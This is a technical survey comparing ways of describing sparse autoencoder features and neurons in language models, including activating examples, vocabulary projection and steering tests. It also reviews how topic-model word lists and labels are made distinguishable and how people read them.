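Activating examples beat both token lists on the input test in every group, by 6.5 to 33 points over the better list. On the output test, projection beat activating examples in four of the seven groups, and TokenChange did so in six. These results only partly support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that both lists beat activating examples on this test across all models and feature types. The lists' largest lead was 8.9 points, and several leads were smaller than the margins of error, which are about 2 to 3 points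 on each score. For Llama's residual stream, activating examples beat projection by 7.6 points.

The output scores also include lucky guesses, because a judge choosing at random among three sets is right a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right set for a fraction $k$ of features and guesses for the rest, its score is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{3}$$

By this formula, the 56.5% for projection on Gemma's residual stream means the judge recognised about 35% of the features. The 35.1% for activating examples on Gemma's MLP features means it recognised about 3%, which is no better than guessing, given the margin of error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually.

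A useless description is more likely to pass the input test for a neuron than for an SAE feature. For an SAE feature, the activations being compared will usually tie at zero, which counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so a useless description would pass about half the time. The high input scores for Llama's neurons therefore don't show that neurons are easier to describe.

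The neurons also had a more elaborate kind of description, chosen from several candidates because it best predicted activations. It raised the input score to 89.8% but did little for the output score, which was 39.0%, still below that of projection.

### What combining the lists adds

Pooled descriptions scored higher than those from activating examples on the input test in all seven groups, and on the output test in six. The input gain for GPT-2's residual stream was 16 points, which is surprising because the added tokens were meant to describe the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description makes the writing model more likely to produce at least one token that activates the feature.

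Joining finished descriptions worked less well for triggers. On Gemma's MLP features, the joined description passed the input test 31.6% of the time, while the activating-example description it contained passed 50.4% of the time by itself. This is probably because the writing model based some sentences on the part about effects, and those sentences would not be expected to activate the feature. The prompt for pooled descriptions put the evidence under separate input and output headings, which is a good reason to label lists the same way on a feature page.

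For Gemma's residual stream, adding TokenChange to the activating examples raised the output score from 49.2% to 61.9%, while adding projection raised it only to 52.0%. TokenChange would be expected to help more because it includes the effects of later layers. But the output test clamps the feature, as TokenChange does to make its list, so the test may favour TokenChange.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had three graduate students take the output test on 100 features, using descriptions made by projection. GPT-4o mini was an acceptable substitute for all three under a statistical test for replacing human annotators, with a margin of 0.15 in the model's favour. Six graduate students then rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma features matched the features' triggers and effects. Descriptions made from activating examples did better on triggers, those made by projection did better on effects,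 and pooled descriptions did best on both.

Projection did somewhat worse on effects in these ratings than expected from the automated test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people may struggle to notice small changes across many texts. They also point out that descriptions written from activating examples may have an advantage on triggers, because the students compared them with the same data used to write them.

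The researchers compared descriptions of another 100 Gemma features by hand to see how often the two sides differ. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the projected tokens pointed to a broader concept, and for 13 they had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so these proportions may not hold for features in general.

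Some of the disagreement may come from the describing model. For one of the features with no clear relation, the input description was "notable locations, organizations, or events", the projection description was about self-reflection, purpose and generalization, and the TokenChange description was about the word "general". If "general" was also prominent among the projected tokens, a reader of the list might have noticed that word rather than the philosophical theme in the model's description.

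### Using outputs to find inputs

An output-based list can sometimes help researchers find what triggers a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia classed as inactive. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the projection and TokenChange descriptions, and a program made 1,450 sequences from the listed tokens. The researchers used tokens from both the top and bottom of the rankings, since a feature might fire on a concept that it suppresses.

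These prompts activated 491 residual-stream features, which the paper reports as 62%, and 85 MLP features, or 9.1%. If the sample was split evenly between the two types, 491 would be 53%. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a beginning-of-text marker and one listed token. Sentences written by Gemini accounted for 12%. One feature that had seemed inactive, with a projected list about games and players, fired on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model wrote about tutorials, bowling and a football video game.

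This shows that a feature can look inactive because the corpus lacks text that activates it. It is weaker evidence that projection identified the trigger, because the paper reports no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen tokens. A token without context at the start of a text is also an unusual input, and a feature that fires there may rarely fire in ordinary writing.

### When projection gives unreadable lists

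Because projection leaves out the later layers, it should work best near the end of the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection descriptions did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

Which layers have readable lists depends on the model, though. Here, a list counts as readable if it passes Liu and Deng's filter, which selects for related top tokens and scores concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers passed, but over half did in the final layer. In Gemma 2, the share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end.

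The early Gemma lists are probably readable because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that records "the current token is 'freezer'" will therefore project back to "freezer". A reader would take this for a word the feature promotes, when it may only be the current token. Llama has separate input and output matrices. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder vectors with the input matrix instead, the early features became readable, but almost none were readable after the first third of the model. If an early feature's output-based list is unreadable, its words may just be found through the input matrix instead.

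These results are more informative about the pattern across layers than about the number of readable features, because Liu and Deng set each cut-off so that half of the features in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model passed it. A different cut-off would have changed the overall share of features that passed, but the pattern for projection stayed nearly the same when they moved the cut-offs between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

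Other features have no readable tokens because they act through attention heads. At each position, a head compares a query with the keys of the positions so far, and takes more information from those that match well. A feature can change what a position looks for, or how strongly later positions attend to it, without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng estimate the match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key in the next layer:

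$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are the two features' directions multiplied by the head's query and key matrices, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in those vectors. They selected features that, as queries, would give over 95% of a head's attention to just ten other features, and features that, as keys, would attract a lot of attention.

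Switching off such a feature changed the attention it was supposed to affect far more than switching off a comparison feature of similar size at the same position. The typical ratio between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 for queries and from 9 to 37 for keys, depending on the model and layer. A feature with a meaningless token list can therefore still have a specific function. The ratios don't show how much the model's final output depends on these features, because they are this large partly due to comparison features with almost no effect.

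Liu and Deng cite a 2024 study by Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin as confirming that many SAE features can be read through projection, also known as the logit lens, as promoting or suppressing specific tokens. If a feature mainly suppresses a group of words, those words are at the bottom of its ranking, and the top may contain nothing coherent. A page that prints only the promoted tokens would then make the feature look meaningless.

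Listing both the tokens a feature promotes most and those it suppresses most helps only if the reader knows which are which. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave tokens from both groups to the model that wrote their descriptions and asked it for a common theme. They acknowledge that they didn't distinguish promotion from suppression, so a feature that makes "war" less likely could get the description "war".

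The output test might not detect this mistake, because half of its texts came from negative clamping. For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", positive clamping produced texts about epidemics and a barn full of worms, while negative clamping produced texts about films and software. If the feature suppressed those issues instead, the two halves would swap, and the judge could still match the set to the description. Many SAE features can't have negative activations in normal use, so the texts from negative clamping show behaviour that these features never cause by themselves.

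### Whether well-described features steer well

If triggers and effects usually matched, features with good descriptions of their triggers should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs that they trained for three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE two scores:

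- **Interpretability:** how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to predict which new passages would activate it.
- **Steering:** how well the steered text included the described concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A judge rated each from 0 to 2, and the score was their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. So the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear relation among the least sparse ones.

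These figures compare whole dictionaries, so a researcher can't tell from them whether a particular feature with a good description will steer well. The steering scores also averaged only between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, which suggests that most of the features hardly steered.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that did steer by choosing those that, when turned up, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. The average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. They tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of this gain probably comes from choosing the best of several results.

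After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. That doesn't quite follow, because they used each SAE's percentage improvement rather than its new steering score. For example, an SAE whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.30 would improve by 200%, while a more interpretable one that rose from 0.20 to 0.50 would improve by only 150%, despite scoring higher both before and after selection.

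Some evidence suggests a mismatch for individual features too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several scores based on triggers and one based on intervention. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons affected the output.

More careful labelling seems to narrow the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags users had given posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature got the label "baseball", for example, if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They removed features that had little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning,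 though asking the model to write about the topic still worked better.

Keeping features with little direct effect, instead of removing them, made only a modest difference. Most of the selected features steered the model towards their labels, even though the labels came entirely from what activated the features. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so better wording can't fully explain their advantage.

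Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that an input-based label can be a good guide to a feature's effect if the match is strict enough, but not that triggers and effects match for most features. The method keeps only the best matches to popular topics, and one would expect the triggers and effects of a feature for a topic like baseball to coincide. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, while the earlier benchmark they compare against used one strength for all of them.

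### How to test a list of effects

Measuring precision and recall tests whether a list describes a feature's triggers. To test its effects, a researcher can switch the feature off in places where it normally fires and see what happens to the listed tokens. Let $P$ be a random sample of such places, taken from the whole range of activations. The feature's effect on token $u$ is

$$\Delta(u)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\ell_p(u)-\ell_p^{\,f=0}(u)\big]$$

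where $\ell_p(u)$ is the token's logit at place $p$ and $\ell_p^{\,f=0}(u)$ is its logit with the feature off. A list of promoted tokens passes if $\Delta$ is clearly higher for those tokens than for others of similar frequency, and higher than it is when a comparison feature is switched off instead. For a list of suppressed tokens, $\Delta$ should be clearly lower.

Switching a feature off measures its effect at its natural strength and in its natural contexts, including the effects of every later layer. Switching off the business feature should make "war" less likely after "trade" in the financial stories where it fires. If the probability of "war" changes only when a researcher clamps the feature to a high value in unrelated text, the list describes what the feature can do under steering, which is useful to know but is not its normal role.

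Liu and Deng ran a similar test in which they switched features off. This typically changed the logit of the top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most. They also ignored the direction of the change, so a token that the feature was supposed to promote would have counted even if the feature suppressed it.

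## How finely a list can separate overlapping concepts

A list can accurately show what triggers a feature, or what the feature does, and still fit several other features just as well. This problem first appeared in topic models, whose word lists overlap because related topics share their most common words.

### Words that two topics share

Suppose a topic model of news articles has one topic for baseball and one for basketball, each covering 5% of the text. The most probable words in both are "game", "team" and "season", so their three-word lists would be identical. "Inning" would separate them, but even in the baseball topic it is much less probable than "game". These are invented numbers for baseball:

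| Word | Probability in the topic | Rate in the corpus | Ratio | Relevance, λ = 1 | Relevance, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.050 | 0.010 | 5 | −3.00 | 0.23 |
| team | 0.045 | 0.009 | 5 | −3.10 | 0.20 |
| season | 0.030 | 0.006 | 5 | −3.51 | 0.07 |
| inning | 0.012 | 0.0006 | 20 | −4.42 | 0.77 |

The ratio divides a word's probability in the topic by its rate in the whole corpus, and it puts "inning" first. It also has a simple interpretation:

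$$\frac{p(w\mid z)}{p(w)}=\frac{p(z\mid w)}{p(z)}$$

Baseball covers 5% of the text, so a ratio of 5 for "game" means that a quarter of the word's uses belong to the baseball topic. A ratio of 20 for "inning", the highest possible here, means that all of its uses do.

Ranking by the ratio alone doesn't work well, because a misspelling that occurs once, in a baseball article, also has a ratio of 20. LDAvis, a tool for browsing topic models, therefore ranks words by relevance, which mixes the two quantities:

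$$r(w,z)=\lambda\log p(w\mid z)+(1-\lambda)\log\frac{p(w\mid z)}{p(w)}$$

At λ = 1 this score gives the ordinary list. At λ = 0.3 "inning" leads, while a misspelling with a probability of one in a million scores −2.05 and stays far down the list. As λ falls, "inning" passes "season" at about 0.60, "team" at 0.51 and "game" at 0.49, so its rank depends on the λ chosen.

Relevance compares a topic with the whole corpus, though, not with the topic it is most likely to be confused with. Suppose "coach" has a probability of 0.010 in both sports topics and never occurs elsewhere. Its ratio is 10, and at λ = 0.3 it scores just above "game". It would move up the basketball list too, so both lists would gain a word that doesn't help readers distinguish the two topics.

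### Comparing a topic with its neighbours

In Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, the comparison set is a choice. If $\beta_{wz}$ is the rate at which topic $z$ uses word $w$, the word's exclusivity to that topic is

$$\phi_{wz}=\frac{\beta_{wz}}{\sum_{j\in S}\beta_{wj}}$$

where $S$ is a set of topics that includes $z$. They worked with news articles that editors had sorted into a tree of topics, and they suggest using a topic's siblings in the tree. With only baseball and basketball in the set, the exclusivity of "coach" is 0.5 and that of "inning" is 1.

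They combine exclusivity with frequency in a score called FREX. Each word gets two percentile ranks within the topic, one for exclusivity ($E$) and one for frequency ($F$), and the score is their harmonic mean, here with equal weights:

$$\text{FREX}=\left(\frac{0.5}{E}+\frac{0.5}{F}\right)^{-1}$$

A word's FREX score is the harmonic mean of its frequency and exclusivity percentiles, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filler word at the 99.9th percentile for frequency but only the 10th for exclusivity has a FREX score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. A word at the 90th percentile for both has a FREX score of 0.90.

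Airoldi and Bischof tested the score with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They fitted models with 10, 25, 50 and 100 topics to 2,246 documents, after removing stop words and proper nouns, and compared three kinds of list:

- words from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), ranked by frequency;
- words from the same LDA model, reranked by FREX;
- words from their own model, a version without the tree, ranked by FREX.

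Reranking made the lists much more distinct. With five words for each of 100 topics, 52% of the words in the frequency lists were unique, compared with 97% after reranking and nearly 100% with the new model.

The workers then saw five words from a topic plus an intruder from another topic's top twenty, and had to pick it out. With the frequency lists, they succeeded about half the time for small models and 40% of the time for models with 100 topics. Reranking the LDA words helped in models with few topics but made almost no difference at 50 and 100 topics. With the new model, workers found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time at every size.

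Workers also rated the lists for coherence on a scale from 1 to 3. The new model's lists averaged about 2.6, while the reranked LDA lists for 100 topics had the lowest average, below 2.

So lists can be almost completely distinct and still be hard to read. Airoldi and Bischof attribute this to LDA's poor estimates of how exclusive rare words are. By raw counts, a word that occurs once is 100% exclusive to the topic it is assigned to. Their model pulls each word's rates in different topics towards one another, so it takes more evidence for a rare word to look exclusive.

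That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Airoldi and Bischof didn't test their own model's words ranked by frequency, so some of the advantage may come from better topics rather than better ranking. The LDA result is clearer because only the ranking changed.

Reranking can also fix a different problem from the one it seems to fix. Chi, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Topic representation*, multiplied each word's probability in a topic by a weight that grows with its distance from the word's probabilities in the other topics:

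$$\text{weight}(w,z)=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq z}\big(p(w\mid z)-p(w\mid i)\big)^2}$$

A 100-topic LDA model of newsgroup posts had a baseball topic whose top four words were "year", "game", "baseball" and "games". The top twenty also included "articles", which was in the top lists of 35 topics, and "don", a remnant of "don't". Reranking the words removed both and put "baseball" first.

That is a real improvement, but it mostly separates baseball from the vocabulary of newsgroup posts in general. Consider two words with the same probability $p$ in the baseball topic, one that no other topic uses and one that basketball uses equally often. In a model with 100 topics, their weights are

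$$p\sqrt{99}\quad\text{and}\quad p\sqrt{98}$$

which differ by only half a percent. The formula penalizes words that are common in most topics but hardly notices a word shared by two.

The new baseball list is more specific, but it helps most if the reader already follows baseball. Nine words entered the list, and seven of them were names of teams or players, such as "braves", "mets" and "alomar". The words that dropped out included "league" and "play".

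### Recognizing a mixed list

Counting shared words measures how much two lists overlap, but people might still see lists that share words as different, or lists that share none as the same. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called Topic Word Mixing to test whether people can tell topics apart. A person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half the items show the top eight words of one topic, and the other half show the top four words from each of two topics.

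They paired each topic with the one most like it, according to a separate model that turns words into vectors. They printed half the words in bold so that people wouldn't have to sort them. In items that mixed two topics, the bold words were those from one topic, while in single-topic items they were chosen at random.

Prouteau and colleagues extracted topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, using six kinds of topic model and running each with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five philosophy students judged 467 items each. Despite their training in the subject, their agreement was only fair after adjusting for chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement.

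Top2Vec, whose topics share almost no top words, had the best F1 score, 0.80. But shared words didn't fully determine the results. Of the two versions of the CFMF model, the one with more shared words produced lists that people found easier to tell apart.

Results on this task also depend on whether each list makes sense by itself. If a single topic's eight words don't fit together, people will probably answer "two", and if both halves of a mixed item are muddled, people can't see a boundary between them. Prouteau and colleagues make the same point. Top2Vec's lists did best on this task but worst in their test of finding an intruder, so topics can be clearly separated from each other even when each is hard to read.

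The items that could show complete confusion between two lists are also the hardest to build, because those lists share the most words. If the top four words for baseball and basketball had three in common, combining them would give only five different words.

### Shared tokens in vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection also has a frequent-word problem, because common words often have long output vectors. Suppose a feature has the vector (1, 2), "the" has the output vector (4, 1), and "debt" has the output vector (1, 2). "The" ranks first, with a score of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 against 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for "debt", even though the vector for "debt" points in exactly the feature's direction (a cosine of 1) and the cosine for "the" is only 0.65.

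Dividing by length would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a token whose vector has an ordinary length and points in roughly the same direction as hundreds of features. Shu and colleagues describe a correction from Wu and colleagues (2025) that chooses words by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tokens that score well for many features rank lower because they are poor clues to any one of them.

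A simplified calculation with two features shows the principle. Let the second feature have the vector (2, 1), so that "the" scores 9 for it and "debt" scores 4. If we turn each token's scores into shares in the way a language model turns logits into probabilities, the first feature's share of "the" is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{9}}\approx 0.05$$

and its share of "debt" is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{4}}\approx 0.73$$

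"Debt" now leads easily. These shares are the counterpart of $p(z\mid w)$ in a topic model, the quantity behind the ratio for "inning".

The approach also inherits a weakness from topic models. If a dictionary contained ten features with almost the same direction as the first one, each feature's share of "debt" would be only about a tenth. A stray token that only one of them promoted could then outrank "debt" in that feature's list. This would make the feature easier to distinguish from others in the dictionary, but the reader would have a harder time seeing what it is about. SAE dictionaries contain groups of closely related features, so this could easily happen.

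### When features divide a concept

Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a hundred or so features for "the" and three for base64.

Splitting makes short lists ambiguous, but each list can still be accurate. Feature absorption is worse, because the general feature fails to fire on some examples of its own concept. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for animals and another for elephants. With absorption, the animal feature fires on "dog", "horse" and "rabbit" but not on "elephant", because the elephant feature also encodes "animal".

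The training objective of a basic SAE encourages this. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the direction for "animal" and $\mathbf{e}$ the direction for whatever is particular to elephants, both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose the model's state at "elephant" is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e}$. The SAE can reconstruct the state perfectly in two ways:

| Features used | Activations | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|
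| $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ | 1 and 1 | 2α |
| $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$ | √2 | 1.41α |

The second solution has a 29% lower sparsity penalty, so training favours an elephant feature that contains the animal direction and an animal feature that stays off for elephants. Training also favours this solution in SAEs that limit the number of active features, because it leaves room for one more.

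A top-token list for the animal feature wouldn't reveal that the feature fails to fire on "elephant". Few people would notice the word missing from a list of ten animals, and those who did would probably assume it ranked just below the top ten. Measuring precision would expose the problem, because some text that fits the label "animals" wouldn't activate the feature. Absorption might also explain some narrow features. For example, Han and colleagues found a feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", which other features in the dictionary might cover. They tested the feature by itself, so this is only a guess.

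The boundaries between neighbouring features also depend partly on chance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same data several times with different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if a second dictionary had one whose direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the five models where a single direction most distorted the rankings of important features, only 47% to 63% of all features were shared. Those models had small dictionaries, with 3,072 to 16,384 features, so the figures may not apply to the large public ones. Still, a display that distinguishes two neighbours may reflect a boundary that another training run would put somewhere else.

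### One label for many features

Written labels can overlap even more than lists do because they are so short. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often different features had the same label in an earlier project. Experts in that project had labeled features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand, usually in about three words.

The 722 features had only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features, and 82% of features shared a label with at least one other. To express this as a single number, McCann calculates how uncertain a reader remains about which feature is meant after reading its label:

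$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$ and $N$ is the total. The result is 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features. Without any label, the uncertainty would be 9.5 bits.

The experts' labels often left out distinctions they had noticed. They labeled multiple features "plural nouns", but recorded in separate notes that one fired in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages.

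These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a dictionary as a whole, because the experts didn't label a random sample. Many labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, and McCann acknowledges that the Gemma features come largely from one conceptual area. The 101 "plural nouns" features also come from many places in two models. Some may represent the same information at successive layers, so giving them the same label isn't necessarily a mistake.

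The count is too low in another way, because it includes only exact matches. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" count as different labels, although "NP" means "noun phrase" and few readers would see a difference.

The same weakness affects one of McCann's proposed remedies, which divides a label's score by the number of features that share it. "Plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score, but someone could restore it by calling the features "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on. The other remedy, a discrimination score, is harder to cheat:

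1. For a feature $f$, find the eight features that fire on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each neighbour $g$, choose four pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Give a judge model the description of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that really activates $f$.

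A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, even if it is accurate. Adding a number to it wouldn't help the judge. Under ordinary scoring, which uses mostly unrelated text for comparison, "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features.

McCann proposes the score but doesn't run it. The score also misses features that divide a concept cleanly, because a feature's neighbours are chosen from those that fire in the same places, and these features fire in different places. Measured token by token, the overlap between the animal and elephant features would be zero, so neither would be chosen as the other's neighbour.

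### Random negatives and near neighbours

Delisle and Tan chose each feature's neighbours by the similarity of their decoder vectors, which can find features that never fire together. They had one language model describe each feature and another use only that description to predict whether the feature fires on a piece of text. They tested the predictions on up to 50 texts that activate the feature, up to 50 random negatives, and up to 50 hard negatives. Random negatives were any texts that don't activate the feature. Hard negatives also had to activate a feature with a similar decoder vector.

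The measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen activating text than to a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages for 100 randomly chosen features in each model's ordinary SAE, with Qwen and Mistral taking turns to write the descriptions.

| Model | Qwen writes: random | Qwen writes: hard | Mistral writes: random | Mistral writes: hard |
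|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

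Hard negatives lowered the score in all 16 comparisons. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen's descriptions and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral's. Guessing scores 0.5, so the descriptions lost roughly 30% to 40% of their apparent advantage over guessing.

The differences between models also shrank on hard negatives. With Qwen's descriptions, Gemma-2-9B led GPT-2 by 0.08 on random negatives, but the two were level on hard ones. The larger model's descriptions were better at identifying the general subject but no better at separating a feature from its neighbours.

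This is good evidence that scores based on random text overstate how precise descriptions are, but the describing models may not account for the whole gap. If absorption keeps a feature from activating on some examples of its concept, a correct description of the concept will still fit some of the hard negatives. The experiment tested written descriptions, so a list of tokens might have done better or worse on the same examples. The describing model also never saw the neighbours' text, and a description written to distinguish the feature from a named neighbour would very likely have done better.

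### Labels at different levels

Two descriptions can also disagree about how broad a feature is. Some clear cases come from SAEVerbalizer, a language model that Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained to explain features without showing it any example text. A feature's decoder direction is added to the model's internal state, and the model then writes a description. Its training data included up to 48,000 features with Neuronpedia descriptions that had passed a quality check.

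Neuronpedia describes one feature of Gemma 3 27B as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer describes it as "forever". In the feature's top examples, the token with the highest activation is always "forever". Anyone who saw the top-token list would probably prefer SAEVerbalizer's description.

Top examples can't settle whether "forever" or a broader description fits the feature better. A researcher should test sentences that contain "eternal" or "everlasting" but not "forever". If the feature fires on them, even weakly, the broader description has some merit. If it stays at zero, "forever" is the right label, and "eternal" may well belong to a neighbouring feature.

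For another feature, Neuronpedia's description is "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer's is "lively atmosphere". But in all the top examples the activation peaks on the word "lively", in text about debates and music as well as places, so the token alone would have been more accurate than either description.

Meng and colleagues selected these cases because the descriptions differed, so the cases don't show how often descriptions differ in general. On the model's broadest test set, a judge found that SAEVerbalizer's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't establish that either description is correct. When two descriptions disagree, they could be describing the feature at different levels, or at least one could be wrong.

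SAEVerbalizer also gives nearly matching descriptions to some features whose directions differ. It described one feature as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", but the cosine between their decoder vectors is only 0.09. For "recent events and time" and "recent events", it is 0.18. A test that picks neighbours by decoder similarity would therefore miss pairs whose descriptions a reader could barely tell apart.

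### What a display would need

When a feature page shows only one list at a time, readers have to find overlaps themselves, which is impractical in a dictionary of 262,000 features. Showing how neighbouring features differ requires finding the neighbours first, and no single method finds them all. A reasonable design would be to run separate searches for features that fire in the same places, features with similar decoder vectors and features with similar labels, and to show the closest few from each search.

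A list comparing overlapping topics should separate the words they share from the words that distinguish them. For baseball and basketball, "game", "team" and "season" would appear once, as common to both, with "inning" on one side and a word such as "rebound" on the other. The shared words should stay in the list because they show that both topics are about sport. A single word cloud can't do this well, because font size shows only one quantity and the reader needs to know both how common a word is in a topic and how exclusive it is to that topic. Two columns of numbers would show both, as would a chart with frequency on one axis and exclusivity on the other.

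For output-based lists, subtracting one feature's vector from the other gives the distinguishing tokens directly. Leaving out the layer norm, the scores are

$$W_U(\mathbf{v}_f-\mathbf{v}_g)$$

Take the feature vectors from before, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and subtract the second from the first to get (−1, 1). Projected onto this difference, "repay", with output vector (0, 2), scores 2, "debt", at (1, 2), scores 1, and "loan", at (2, 0), scores −2. "Debt" ranked first of the three on the first feature's own list, but "repay" is better evidence for the first feature over the second, and "loan" is the best evidence for the second. Long output vectors can still distort a list ranked by these scores, so it needs the same correction for length as any other projection.

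For input-based lists, the near misses that help describe one feature can also point to its neighbours. Below "dog", "horse" and "rabbit", for example, the page could print "silent on: elephant" and link to the feature that fires on "elephant" instead.

Some features differ only in the contexts where they fire, and no arrangement of tokens can separate them. If two features both fire on "the", one in algebra and the other in recipes, readers need two passages to tell them apart, one where only the first feature fires and one where only the second does. If a search of a large and varied corpus can't find such a pair, the page might as well show the two features as one.

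## What user studies of topic displays found

Separating a feature's distinctive words from those it shares with its neighbours helps only if people read such displays well. Researchers first studied this with topic models, and they measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a list looks coherent, meaning that its words seem to belong together. The second is whether a label written from the list fits the topic's documents. The third is whether a reader can use the display, for example to find a word, compare two weights or name the main complaints in a set of reviews.

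### Whether the words look coherent

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced word intrusion, the test of coherence that Airoldi and Bischof later used. People see a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, and try to spot the intruder. Most people readily pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

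The score for a topic, its model precision, is the fraction of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k^m=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big(i_{k,s}^m=\omega_k^m\big)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder for topic $k$ of model $m$, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that person $s$ chose, and $S$ is the number of people. If seven of eight people choose the intruder, the score is 0.875. Guessing would give about 0.17.

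Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model: LDA, the older pLSI, and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed stop words, and also proper nouns because early versions of the test had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each job.

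Chang and colleagues also held out 20% of the documents and measured how well each model predicted the words in them, which was the usual way to compare topic models. The correlated topic model generally predicted best, but its topics scored worst in the tests with people. In both corpora, of the nine fitted models, those that predicted better tended to have lower model precision. The researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as larger models make them more fine-grained.

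The correlated model's lead in prediction was small and depended on the measure. It gave the held-out words the highest likelihood in only three of the six combinations of corpus and number of topics, but it did best in five of the six on a second measure, based on how highly it ranked the words that occurred. Its largest lead over LDA in likelihood, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, was about 4% more probability per word. The result is good evidence that prediction can't be used as a measure of coherence, but weaker evidence that improving one harms the other.

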